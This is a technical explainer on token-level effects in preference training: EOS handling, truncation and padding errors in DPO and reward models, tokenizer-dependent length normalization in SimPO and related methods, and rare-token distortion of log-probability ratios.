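When a language model generates the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, the software stops generation and returns the answer. In chat models, the token that closes the assistant's turn usually serves as the EOS token. Many reward models also compute their score at the EOS token, because only the last position can attend to the whole prompt and response.

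A faulty end-of-sequence token changes one term in a long sum in DPO, but in a reward model it can change the position that supplies the entire score.

### Why EOS stays in the margin

Both responses in a preference pair normally end in EOS, but the two EOS terms in the DPO margin don't cancel, because each EOS follows different text. If training lowers the log-probability of EOS by 2 after the chosen response and by 0.5 after the rejected one, the two terms together change the margin by 0.1 × (−2 + 0.5) = −0.15 at β = 0.1.

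EOS also competes with the words at every earlier position. Suppose a single parameter b raises the logit of EOS everywhere. Let p be the probability of EOS at the end of a response, and S the sum of its probabilities at all earlier positions. Raising b makes the final token more likely and every earlier word less likely, so the response's log-probability changes at the rate (1 − p) − S. Subtracting the rejected response's rate from the chosen one's gives

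(p⁻ − p⁺) + (S⁻ − S⁺).

Suppose a chosen response has 300 tokens before EOS and a rejected one has 200. The model gives EOS a probability of 0.001 at each of these positions, 0.9 at the end of the chosen response and 0.6 at the end of the rejected one. The rate is then (0.6 − 0.9) + (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.4, so the first DPO step lowers b. This makes stopping less likely everywhere, even though the chosen response ended in EOS. A real network controls EOS through many parameters, so the formula shows only the direction of the effect, which is toward longer answers when the chosen responses are longer or end more predictably.

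### The 2024 study of reference policies

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) mainly studied how strongly β should tie the policy to its reference model, but they also measured what DPO does to individual tokens. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral 7B and one from the Tulu 2 series, on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 had scored four answers to each prompt in this dataset. The best answer became the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected response.

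The table shows the Mistral results. The score is from AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and the last two columns show the percentage of held-out pairs ranked correctly.

| β | AlpacaEval 2 score | Ranking by implicit reward | Ranking by the policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8 | 49.5 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4 | 51.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6 | 54.4 |
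| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6 | 70.4 |

A β well below the usual 0.1 worked best. The Tulu model did best at 0.02 but degenerated at 0.005.

To explain this sensitivity, Liu and colleagues computed the average log-ratio of each token in the vocabulary on the held-out UltraFeedback data for the Mistral models. Most tokens had become less probable. A small group had changed far more than the rest, and this group grew as β fell. Among the tokens that occurred at least 100 times (averages for rarer ones are less reliable), EOS had lost the most probability. It lost more at smaller β, where the models generally wrote longer answers. At β = 0.01, the average output length was 359.4, compared with 205.0 before DPO.

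A version of the loss without a reference model changed the probability of EOS more drastically than DPO did, and the outputs reached an average length of 744.5. The difference between EOS after chosen responses and EOS after rejected ones was larger under DPO. The reference model therefore seems to limit the drift in EOS probability without preventing it.

An important weakness of the per-token averages as evidence about stopping is that other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses. A policy that has learned to give fuller answers will give EOS a low probability after a short response, even if it ends its own answers properly.

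### Measurements from 2026

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) found the same loss of probability when training models to talk with autistic children in Chinese without agreeing with the children's mistakes. They ran DPO on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 912 pairs. When they then gave the model a dialogue with a complete reference answer, the probability of EOS as the next token was much lower than before DPO. When they let the model continue for 16 more tokens, EOS remained less probable than before DPO, and its probability never rose above 0.3 in more cases than before.

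In free generation, the average answer grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and the rate of repeated four-token sequences rose from 1.0 to 4.1 percent. In one example, the model generated a correction for a child who thought excavators have wings, then repeatedly generated a question about what type of machine it was.

Lai and colleagues blame the tokens that both responses share. They tested this by changing the weight of these tokens in the loss and doubling the weight of the differing tokens in whichever response they reweighted.

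| Training | Shared tokens, chosen side | Shared tokens, rejected side | Average answer (tokens) | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 9.54 | 0.98 |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 17.76 | 4.13 |
| Chosen side reweighted | 0.5 | 1 | 17.16 | 5.28 |
| Both sides reweighted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.00 | 1.41 |
| Rejected side reweighted | 1 | 0.5 | 7.75 | 0.33 |
| Shared tokens removed | 0 | 0 | 9.32 | 0.45 |

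Answers were long whenever the shared tokens in the rejected response kept their full weight. EOS ends both responses, so it presumably counts as a shared token. If so, the pattern would fit the idea that DPO teaches the model not to stop by lowering the probability of EOS after rejected responses. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of EOS, because it also changed the weights of all the other shared tokens.

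The chosen responses were also longer than the rejected ones, averaging 16.3 characters against 12.8, which could have taught the model to write more. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 rewrite the responses more freely, the gap more than doubled to 7.6 characters, but the average DPO answer grew only from 17.8 to 19.2 tokens. The length gap is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, although the freely rewritten pairs also shared less text.

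### How much of the growth in length EOS can explain

A small drop in the log-probability of EOS can make answers much longer. If a model has the same chance of stopping after every sentence, its average length is inversely proportional to that chance. The 75 percent growth in the 2024 Mistral model then requires the chance to fall by 43 percent, a log-ratio of only −0.56. Outside DPO, *The Devil is in the EOS*, a 2025 paper on image captioning, cites a low EOS probability as one reason why models trained on long captions keep writing after they have described everything.

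A policy may make EOS less likely because it has learned to write longer answers for other reasons, so the size of the effect doesn't establish its cause. For example, annotators often prefer longer answers, sometimes rightly. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained models on MultiPref, a dataset of human judgments, and found that DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 68 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model.

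Another explanation is the number of terms in the sum. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that DPO favors length because every token has the same weight and the chosen response usually has more tokens. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SamPO, a DPO variant that addresses this by down-sampling tokens. In the MultiPref tests, however, SamPO increased length more than DPO did, by 38 percent for the small model and 7 percent for the large one. Token counts alone are therefore a poor explanation of the drift on that dataset.

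*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) argues that an imbalance in the loss makes DPO learn more from pairs with a longer chosen response than from pairs with a shorter one. Its remedy multiplies the term for token t by γᵗ, with γ below 1. This also nearly removes EOS from the margin: with γ = 0.98, an EOS after 300 tokens has a weight of 0.002. Shorter answers under this method could therefore result from correcting the imbalance or from reducing the weight of EOS.

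A mismatch between end tokens can also lengthen answers. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities for the tokens the student samples. The student, a Qwen3 base model, usually stopped with the general end-of-text token, while the teacher used the token that closes a message. Training therefore made the student's end token less probable, even where the teacher would also have stopped, and the student often continued after a correct answer. Letting the software stop at either token didn't correct the training signal. A similar mismatch could arise in DPO if the preference data end with one token and the policy normally uses another, but this is an inference.

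A direct test would remove only the two EOS terms from the DPO sum and compare answer lengths. *InSPO* (2025) mentions leaving out EOS as an option, but nobody appears to have published this comparison. Even this test would still affect EOS, because the S⁻ − S⁺ term in the formula above would remain, and it pushes EOS down when the chosen response is longer.

### When only one response loses its end marker

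Truncation can make the end-of-sequence (EOS) token a label for the better response, because responses that exceed the length limit can lose the token. In the 2025 tests for Hugging Face's DPO trainer, the routine adds EOS to each response before it applies the length limit, so a limit of one token leaves only " blue" and " green". A user fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct described the same problem in *eos token is truncated when max_length is shorter than the total input*.

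In the Hugging Face test both responses lose EOS, but in real data often only the longer one does. If the limit is 512 tokens, a chosen response of 600 tokens loses its last 88 tokens and its EOS, while a rejected response of 300 stays whole. The table shows what happens to this pair if the policy lowers the log-probability of EOS by 5 at the end of every response. It gives the effect on the margin at β = 0.1, and on the loss if the margin was zero.

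| Responses that keep EOS | Change in the margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.693 |
| Only the rejected one | +0.5 | 0.474 |
| Only the chosen one | −0.5 | 0.974 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.693 |

If only the rejected response keeps its EOS token, the policy can lower the DPO loss by making EOS less likely, without learning anything about the text. The loss has no EOS term for the chosen response to oppose this, so the policy learns not to stop. Making EOS less likely everywhere doesn't lower the loss when both responses keep the token.

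Pairs in which only the rejected response was truncated raise the probability of EOS instead, but they may not offset the effect. If the reference model already gives EOS a probability of 0.8 after the chosen response, the log-ratio for EOS can rise by at most 0.22, which adds 0.022 to the margin, but it can fall without limit. In many datasets, the chosen response is also usually the longer one, so it is more likely to be truncated.

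The simplest remedy is to discard pairs in which either response is too long. Another is to leave EOS out of both sums whenever truncation has removed it from one, which is the case *InSPO* describes. Adding EOS to the truncated text would also restore the symmetry, but it would teach the model that a good answer may stop mid-sentence.

### Where a reward model reads its score

For a reward model, losing EOS means that the score comes from a different token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, printed the scores at each position when they reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts. Their reward model with 1 billion parameters gave these scores at the end of one summary:

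| Token | "leave" | "me" | "alone" | "?" | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Only the score at EOS is valid, because training computes the loss only there. Reading the score one position early lowers it by 0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an equally good response scored at EOS would then be preferred 60 percent of the time. If truncation also removed the question mark, the score would be read at "alone", and the other response would be preferred 92 percent of the time. This is only one example, but Huang and colleagues saw negative scores at almost all other positions in every response and model they examined. The example also fits the large effect that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski saw when they removed the end marker.

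Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured this on a larger scale with seven reward models built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Scores read at the final token ranked 83.9 to 93.5 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 48.0 to 60.1 percent for scores read halfway through each response.

Little of the drop in the larger models is due to half a response containing less information. Nikulkov added two penalties to the loss, one for differences between neighboring scores and one for differences between each score and the final one. The largest model then ranked 88.9 percent of pairs correctly from the halfway point, and its accuracy at the final token stayed the same. The penalties also made the scores smoother. The Llama model's score typically changed by about 3 points from one token to the next without the penalties, and by about 0.25 with them. These are averages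 over whole responses, so the last step may differ, but a reading error should affect a model trained this way less.

Nikulkov's comparison included reward models trained with a DPO-style loss. They were less accurate at the final token (78.2 to 84.4 percent) but reached 73.6 to 79.8 percent halfway. Their reward is a sum over tokens, so it is meaningful at every position, and a missing EOS removes only one term.

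Truncation causes such reading errors in practice. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a case that RewardBench's developers found while investigating why accuracy changed with the batch size. In a batch of five sequences for a Mistral-based reward model from RLHFlow, two ended in ordinary tokens, although the developers had told the tokenizer to add EOS. Both also began with two BOS tokens. The developers turned truncation off and moved the padding to the left, so that the last real token is always in the final position. Together, the two changes reduced the variation, but small numerical differences remained.

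If truncation also affects the training data, a reward model can learn from it. When mostly chosen responses lose EOS, the model could fit many pairs by giving a high score at an ordinary final token and a low score at EOS. The model might then favor unfinished answers. This is an inference from the loss, and no published test appears to cover it.

In reinforcement learning, a policy can omit EOS by writing until it reaches the length limit. Huang and colleagues replace the score of such a response with −1, which gives every response a defined reward and usually discourages long ones. But the replacement lowers the reward only if the response would otherwise have scored above −1. Their largest reward model gave one summary from a fine-tuned model a score of −3.42, so the same summary without EOS would have received a higher reward of −1.

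Some reward models depend less on a single token. *AdaJudge* (2026) combines the last token with an average over all tokens and an attention-weighted summary. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) joins the state at the end-of-turn token to an average over the answer, and uses the last remaining position if truncation has removed that token. But averaging alone can be worse. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) used reward scores to select the safest of several responses, and reading the last token gave better results than averaging did on seven of eight measures.

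### When padding and EOS are the same token

Programs process several sequences at once and add padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. Many models have no padding token, so developers often use the end-of-sequence (EOS) token instead, which can cause a reading error even without truncation.

Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and reads the score one position before it. If the sequence ends in "alone", "?", EOS, padding, padding, the code reads the score at EOS. If padding and EOS have the same ID, the search stops at EOS and the code reads the score at "?". In the example above, the score would be 0.24 instead of 0.65.

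A model trained and used with the same error would learn to score responses at their last word. The error causes problems when a model trained with it is run with software that reads the correct position, or when a correctly trained model is run with software that has the error.

The error is larger in formats with more than one EOS. The textbook format in *Reward Auditor* has an EOS between the prompt and the response. The search would stop there, and the code would read the score at the last token of the prompt. A language model's state there can't depend on later text, so both responses would get the same score. The loss would stay at log 2 and the gradient would be zero. An engineer would soon notice this, but reading the score one position early is harder to notice because the reward model may still rank most pairs correctly. Code can avoid both errors by using the attention mask, which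 marks each position as text or padding, instead of searching for a token ID.

Using the EOS token for padding can also stop a model from learning to end its answers. Training code often excludes padding from the loss by token ID, which also excludes the real EOS. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end their summaries.

A related fault affected TRL's trainer for fine-tuning on example answers. vwxyzjn reported in *Learning to generate EOS tokens* that some models never learned to stop, and traced this mainly to the trainer, which may not add EOS to the examples. In a test with the small model OPT-350M, the only EOS tokens in the data were padding. vwxyzjn proposed a template that puts EOS at the end of every example, which helps only if the code distinguishes the real EOS from the padding.

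A shared token doesn't always have this effect. In *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 noticed that the Mistral model from which the 2024 study started used EOS for padding but still ended its turns, and asked why. The model's developers may have packed several conversations into each sequence, which leaves little or no padding to exclude.

DPO won't reliably fix a model that has never learned to stop, because raising the probability of EOS by the same factor after the chosen and rejected responses doesn't lower the loss.

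## Token counts and length normalization in SimPO

SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, whereas DPO sums log-ratios across tokens. Averaging limits the influence of response length, but it also makes the reward depend directly on the tokenizer's token count.

### An average in place of a sum

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, defined the reward as

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) Σ log πθ(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

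where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. SimPO uses no reference model. Its loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − γ ).

The constant γ is the target margin, the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. A pair's weight in the gradient falls to one half when the difference in reward reaches γ, compared with zero in DPO.

SimPO has no reference model, so dividing a response's log-probability by its token count is hard to avoid. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a chosen response of 300 tokens sums to −300 and a rejected response of 200 tokens sums to −200, so the chosen response starts 100 nats lower only because it is longer. DPO avoids this by subtracting the reference model's log-probability, which gives every response an implicit reward of zero at the start of training. Length matters later in DPO, because a longer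 response has more terms that training can change.

Meng and colleagues also wanted the reward to match the quantity that guides generation, roughly the average log-probability. After DPO training, in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen response still had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

### The 2024 results and later comparisons

The evidence for normalization comes mainly from an ablation on two Mistral 7B models. The first was trained on preference data from other models, in which the chosen responses tended to be longer than the rejected ones. The second, an instruction-tuned model, was trained on its own responses, and the chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

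| Training | First model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with averaged log-ratios | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 |

SimPO needs to divide a response's log-probability by its token count. Without this normalization, one model's answers became 26 percent longer and often repetitive, while the other's became 6 percent shorter but still got worse. In DPO, averaging the log-ratios over tokens helped when the data favored long responses and hurt when it didn't.

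SimPO has no consistent lead in later comparisons. *Tulu 3* (2024) tested DPO, SimPO and DPO with averaged log-ratios, and reported that only the last improved on the starting model overall. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), SimPO averaged 62.4 over eleven benchmarks and DPO averaged 63.4 on the same data. The gap was wider on AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO scored 36.1.

Several developers have since adopted SimPO's length averaging but kept the reference model. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Limite 1B* (2026) both use averaged log-ratios with β = 5. Each token's log-ratio therefore has a coefficient of 5/50 = 0.1 in a 50-token response, which is a typical value in ordinary DPO, and 0.01 in a 500-token response. Hugging Face offers this loss as an option called `sigmoid_norm`, which divides by the number of unmasked tokens.

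### Ten tokens or fourteen

Suppose one tokenizer splits the chosen response into 10 tokens and another splits it into 14, and that the models using them give the sentence the same total log-probability, −21. The rejected response has 10 tokens and a total of −20 in both cases. With β = 2, SimPO gives these values:

| | First tokenizer | Second tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the chosen response | 10 | 14 |
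| Total log-probability | −21 | −21 |
| Average log-probability | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| SimPO reward | −4.2 | −3.0 |
| Lead over the rejected response (reward −4.0) | −0.2 | +1.0 |

The sum of the log-probabilities is unchanged, but the average is multiplied by 10/14. Since log-probabilities are negative, this moves the average closer to zero and raises the reward. The first model ranks the pair wrongly and the second ranks it correctly, although both assign the chosen sentence the same probability. With γ = 1, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.77 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

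The DPO margin would be the same under both tokenizers if the reference models also agreed on the totals. With averaged log-ratios, a total log-ratio of +2 would give +0.20 per token under the first tokenizer and +0.14 under the second, and a total of −2 would give −0.20 and −0.14. Finer splitting therefore moves this averaged reward toward zero, whether it is positive or negative, but always raises the SimPO reward.

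If both responses grew from 10 tokens to 14, SimPO would rank them as before, but the difference between their rewards would shrink to 10/14 of its size while γ stayed the same. A difference of 1.4 would become 1.0. Multiplying β by 1.4 would undo the change, but only if the second tokenizer produces 1.4 times as many tokens for all text.

### Code, numbers and finely split languages

In practice, the ratio between two tokenizers' counts varies with the text. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models produce roughly 30 percent more tokens than earlier Claude models for the same text. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 percent more tokens than the median of the models it tested for Bulgarian and 92 percent more for German, so no single value of β could correct for both.

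*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured how many bytes of text an average token covers in 80 models. Fewer bytes per token mean finer splitting.

| Kind of text | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 3.99 | 4.60 | 4.83 |
| Python code | 2.96 | 3.69 | 4.04 |
| Mathematics papers | 3.14 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| C++ code | 2.72 | 3.36 | 3.73 |
| Non-English encyclopedia | 1.88 | 3.38 | 4.17 |

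At the medians, C++ takes 1.37 times as many tokens as news text of the same size, which is close to the ratio of 14 to 10 in the example. This can matter within a single pair when one answer is mostly code and the other mostly prose. Suppose each answer is 1,000 bytes long and has a total log-probability of −300. The prose has 217 tokens and averages −1.38 per token, while the code has 298 tokens and averages −1.01. With β = 2, SimPO gives the code a reward about 0.75 higher solely because it has more tokens. The equal totals are hypothetical and chosen to isolate the effect of token count. In practice, code may well be easier to predict.

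Token counts vary more between tokenizers for numbers than for most other text. A ten-digit number takes four tokens if the tokenizer groups up to three digits, and ten if every digit is a token, as in Llama 2. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that compression varied across tokenizers by about 100 percent for numbers and emoji, and by 20 to 50 percent for other text.

Token counts differ most between languages. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), the same Nepali text took 2.32 tokens per word with GPT-4o's tokenizer, 3.76 with Llama 3's and 6.98 with GPT-4's, while English took about 1.24 with all three. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared African languages with English on translations of the same sentences. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median language took 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English, Amharic 7.4 times and Bambara in the N'Ko script 8.92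 times.

Both responses in a pair are usually in the same language, so fine splitting will rarely reverse a ranking in this way. It will more often change how strongly a pair affects training. If an English pair and its Amharic translation had the same total log-probabilities, the SimPO lead and the coefficient of each token would be about a seventh as large in Amharic, while γ would be the same for both. The extra tokens in Amharic answers help offset the smaller coefficient, but many of them are word fragments that the model can predict almost with certainty. These consequences follow from the formula and the token counts, but none of the tokenizer studies tested them by training a model on preferences.

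Differences in token count also matter for short responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used 647 preference pairs, 549 of them for training. In some pairs, the responses differed only in the name of a software tool and had the same number of words, about 7.5 on average. But if one tool name takes two more tokens than the other in a response of about ten tokens, the token counts used to normalize the log-probabilities differ by a fifth. The training used per-token averages because the model could otherwise have picked the winner by length alone in the other 447 pairs, which concerned style.

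### The pieces of a word

Splitting a word adds tokens but little uncertainty. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "includ", which is almost always followed by one of a few endings such as "e", "ing" or "ed". *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) explains that a model must predict the first piece of a word from the preceding words but can predict later pieces from the earlier ones.

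Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a name probabilities of 0.1, 0.98 and 0.99. Their log-probabilities are −2.30, −0.02 and −0.01, so the first token accounts for almost all of the total, −2.33. The average per token is −0.78, but it would be −2.33 if the name were a single token with the same total probability.

The later pieces also have small gradients, as likely tokens always do. *GAW-PO* (2026) measures a token's gradient by adding up its size over all the logits. By this measure, the gradient is 1.8 for the first piece, 0.04 for the second and 0.02 for the third. The later pieces therefore have little effect at first in DPO. In SimPO, each of them still adds one to the divisor, which reduces the coefficient of the first piece, where the model chose the name.

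Measurements on reasoning models are consistent with this. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that five models were on average more certain about the later pieces of words than about the first, by all four measures tested. The models were also more certain about digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than about ordinary words. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), just over half of all generated tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and these were often word endings or fragments of code and mathematics.

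*How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) found that uncertainty about a whole word was consistently higher than uncertainty about its first token. A first token such as "un" can begin many different words.

### Reweighting the tokens that differ

In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern in longer stretches of text. They had GPT-4 correct each rejected response with as few changes as possible, used the corrected version as the new chosen response, and marked the tokens that differed. During DPO training, the first token of an incorrect stretch usually had a low probability, while the tokens after it had much higher ones because they followed naturally from the first wrong token.

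Their method, DPO-BMC, multiplies the log-ratio of each differing token by

λ = 1 + min(1/p, δ),

where p is the policy's current probability for the token and δ is a cap that worked best at about 3. Tokens common to both responses keep a weight of 1. With δ = 3, a differing token with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 4, and one with a probability of 0.98 gets a weight of about 2. The method penalizes the start of a mistake more heavily than its continuation.

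Jiang and colleagues tested the corrected data and the weights separately. The first two result columns show the average accuracy of Llama 2 7B, and the last two show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Data and loss | Question answering | Mathematics | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| Original pairs, weighted | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
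| Corrected pairs, DPO | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 18.6 |
| Corrected pairs, weighted | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 20.8 |

The weights added 0.5 to 2.2 points, usually less than the corrected data did. Part of the gain from the weights did not depend on a token's position within a mistake. With δ = 1, every differing token gets the same weight of 2, and the model still did better on question answering than with DPO, though worse than with δ = 3.

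The weights also make the loss depend on the tokenizer. If the name from the earlier example is a single token, its whole log-ratio gets a weight of 4. If it is split into three pieces, only the first piece's log-ratio gets that weight, and the others get about 2. The difference is small when the policy and the reference model are both nearly certain about the later pieces, because those pieces then have log-ratios close to zero.

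### Comparing responses token by token

TBPO goes further and models a preference at every token position. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares each token of the chosen response with the token at the same position in the rejected one. At each position, the loss depends on the difference between the two tokens' log-ratios and on a correction for the different texts that precede them. The loss for the pair is the average over all positions up to the last token of the shorter response.

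This makes the result depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. The table shows which tokens TBPO compares from the third position on when the chosen response is "It is Canberra." and the rejected one is "It is Sydney."

| Position | Each city is one token | "Canberra" is two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | " Canberra" and " Sydney" | " Can" and " Sydney" |
| 4 | "." and "." | "berra" and "." |
| 5 | EOS and EOS | "." and EOS |
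| 6 | – | EOS of the chosen response, not compared |

One extra token shifts every later comparison. This shift has no effect in DPO, which adds up each response separately before comparing the two. TBPO applies a nonlinear function at each position and then averages, so different pairings give different losses even when the totals are the same. The second split also removes the chosen response's EOS token from the loss but keeps the rejected response's. In DPO, this imbalance can teach a model not to stop, but the TBPO models in the tests wrote shorter answers than the models trained with other methods.

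The underlying preference model also depends on the token count. Nguyen and colleagues define the probability that one response beats another as the product of the probabilities at each position. If two responses have equal scores at every position, each factor is one half, so the product is 1/1,024 for ten tokens and 1/16,384 for fourteen. An even contest should give one half at any length. The training loss doesn't scale with length in this way because it averages over positions instead of multiplying.

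They prove that a model with enough capacity reaches the best token-level policy by minimizing the loss. The proof works for any fixed tokenizer, but each tokenizer defines a different set of comparisons and so a different problem. On six general benchmarks, the better of the two TBPO versions averaged 70.5 with Llama 3 8B, where DPO averaged 66.2, and 61.0 with Mistral 7B, where DPO averaged 59.3. The two models have different tokenizers, so the gains aren't specific to one vocabulary. But they never changed the tokenization while holding the model and data fixed, and they didn't include SimPO in the experiments.

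### Tokens, characters or bytes

Dividing by the number of bytes would remove the tokenizer from the divisor. If the sentence in the first example is 60 bytes long, its average log-probability is −0.35 per byte whether it has 10 tokens or 14. Researchers who test language models have long had to choose a divisor because they often compare the log-probabilities of answers of different lengths. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends no single rule but notes that dividing by bytes removes the dependence on the tokenizer. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) makes the same point about models that assign the same probability to every string.

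*OLMES* (2024), a standard for such tests, compared four ways to score an answer and chose different ones for different tasks. It divides the answer's log-probability by its number of characters on five benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and uses the plain sum on two. On three others, it subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question. It never divides by the number of tokens. Character normalization can also mislead. On a yes/no benchmark, some models scored slightly higher with it only because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

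Bytes aren't neutral between scripts either. Most Nepali characters take three bytes each, so the figures in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* imply about 18 bytes for a Nepali word and 6 for an English one. With Llama 3's tokenizer, a token covers 4.84 bytes of Nepali and 4.90 bytes of English, so normalizing by bytes instead of tokens would hardly change the balance between the two languages. Counting characters would treat them much more equally.

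Whether SimPO divides by tokens or bytes should matter little when both answers are ordinary English prose. Both have about the same number of bytes per token, so dividing by bytes mostly rescales the reward, and a developer could compensate by multiplying β by about 4.6. The choice should matter more when only one answer contains code, tables or long numbers. Byte counts also have a weakness with such text, since a tokenizer may encode a long run of spaces as one predictable token that adds many bytes to the divisor.

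No published work appears to compare tokens with characters or bytes as units of length in preference training. The alternatives researchers have tested all count tokens. R-DPO adds a term proportional to the difference in token counts, and in the SimPO experiments it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in three of four settings, by at most 2.3 points. SamPO down-samples tokens. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* describes LD-DPO as giving a lower weight to tokens beyond a certain position.

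Fodeh and colleagues come closest to dealing with word pieces. Their method for structured records gives each token a weight and divides the weighted sum by the total weight instead of the number of tokens. If the later pieces of a word had weights near zero, splitting the word would barely change the average. But ignoring those pieces may not help. When Zhou and colleagues left them out of their certainty scores, the scores did not consistently become better at predicting which answers were correct.

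## Rare and under-trained tokens in the log-probability ratio

A log-ratio measures the factor by which a token's probability has changed, regardless of how probable the token is. Suppose training raises a rare token's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ and a common token's from 0.1 to 0.3. The rare token's log-ratio is log 1,000, about 6.9, and the common token's is log 3, about 1.1. At β = 0.1, they add 0.69 and 0.11 to the implicit reward. But in a thousand samples of the next token, the rare token would almost certainly never appear, while the common one would appear about 300 times instead of 100.

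DPO's mathematics correctly allows large relative changes in the probability of rare responses. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a reward advantage of 0.69 at β = 0.1 should make a response about a thousand times more probable, whatever its initial probability. The log-ratio misleads when a preprocessing fault put the rare token into the response, or when someone interprets the log-ratios of tokens that the training data never covered.

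### Weighting log-ratios by probability

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* when they compared finished language models. DPO's reward formula also works in reverse, so for almost any two models p and q, q can be treated as the result of training p on a reward proportional to log q − log p, plus a constant for each prompt. Subtracting log-probabilities then gives every token in the vocabulary a reward as an answer to a given question. They found large differences for what they call "junk" tokens, which neither model would ever output.

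The obvious repair is to multiply each log-ratio by a probability. With p as the weight, the terms p(log q − log p) add up over the vocabulary to −KL(p‖q), the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q. With q as the weight, they add up to KL(q‖p). Neither weight treats the models alike, so swapping the models changes the ranking of the tokens as well as the sign. Averaging the two weighted terms removes this asymmetry and gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

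MWLR = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The weight ½(p + q) is the probability of drawing the token if a coin flip decides which model generates it. The rare token above scores about 0.0000035, and the common token about 0.22.

To test such measures, Christian and colleagues made a known change to a small Gemma model. They fine-tuned it on 360 question-answer pairs to answer questions such as what the best thing in the world is with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". On nine held-out questions, the altered model always answered with one of the ten words. They then scored the vocabulary with eight measures and counted how many of the ten words reached each measure's top ten. The table applies each measure to the rare and the common token from the example, and the last column gives the test result when the chat template matched the one used in training.

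| Measure | Rare token | Common token | Found all ten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | 6.9 | 1.1 | no |
| Log-probabilities cut off at −20 | 6.2 | 1.1 | no |
| Log-probabilities cut off at −10 | 0 | 1.1 | yes |
| Weighted by the starting probability | 0.000000007 | 0.11 | no |
| Weighted by the final probability | 0.0000069 | 0.33 | yes |
| Weighted by the average (MWLR) | 0.0000035 | 0.22 | yes |
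| Weighted by the geometric mean | 0.0000002 | 0.19 | no |
| Jensen-Shannon version | 0.0000003 | 0.10 | yes |

A cutoff at −20 hardly helps, because it still leaves the rare token far ahead. Weighting by the starting probability or the geometric mean suppresses junk, but it probably suppresses the planted words too, since they must have been unlikely answers before the fine-tuning. For a word whose probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, the score is 0.00001 when weighted by the starting probability, 0.004 by the geometric mean and 0.58 by the average.

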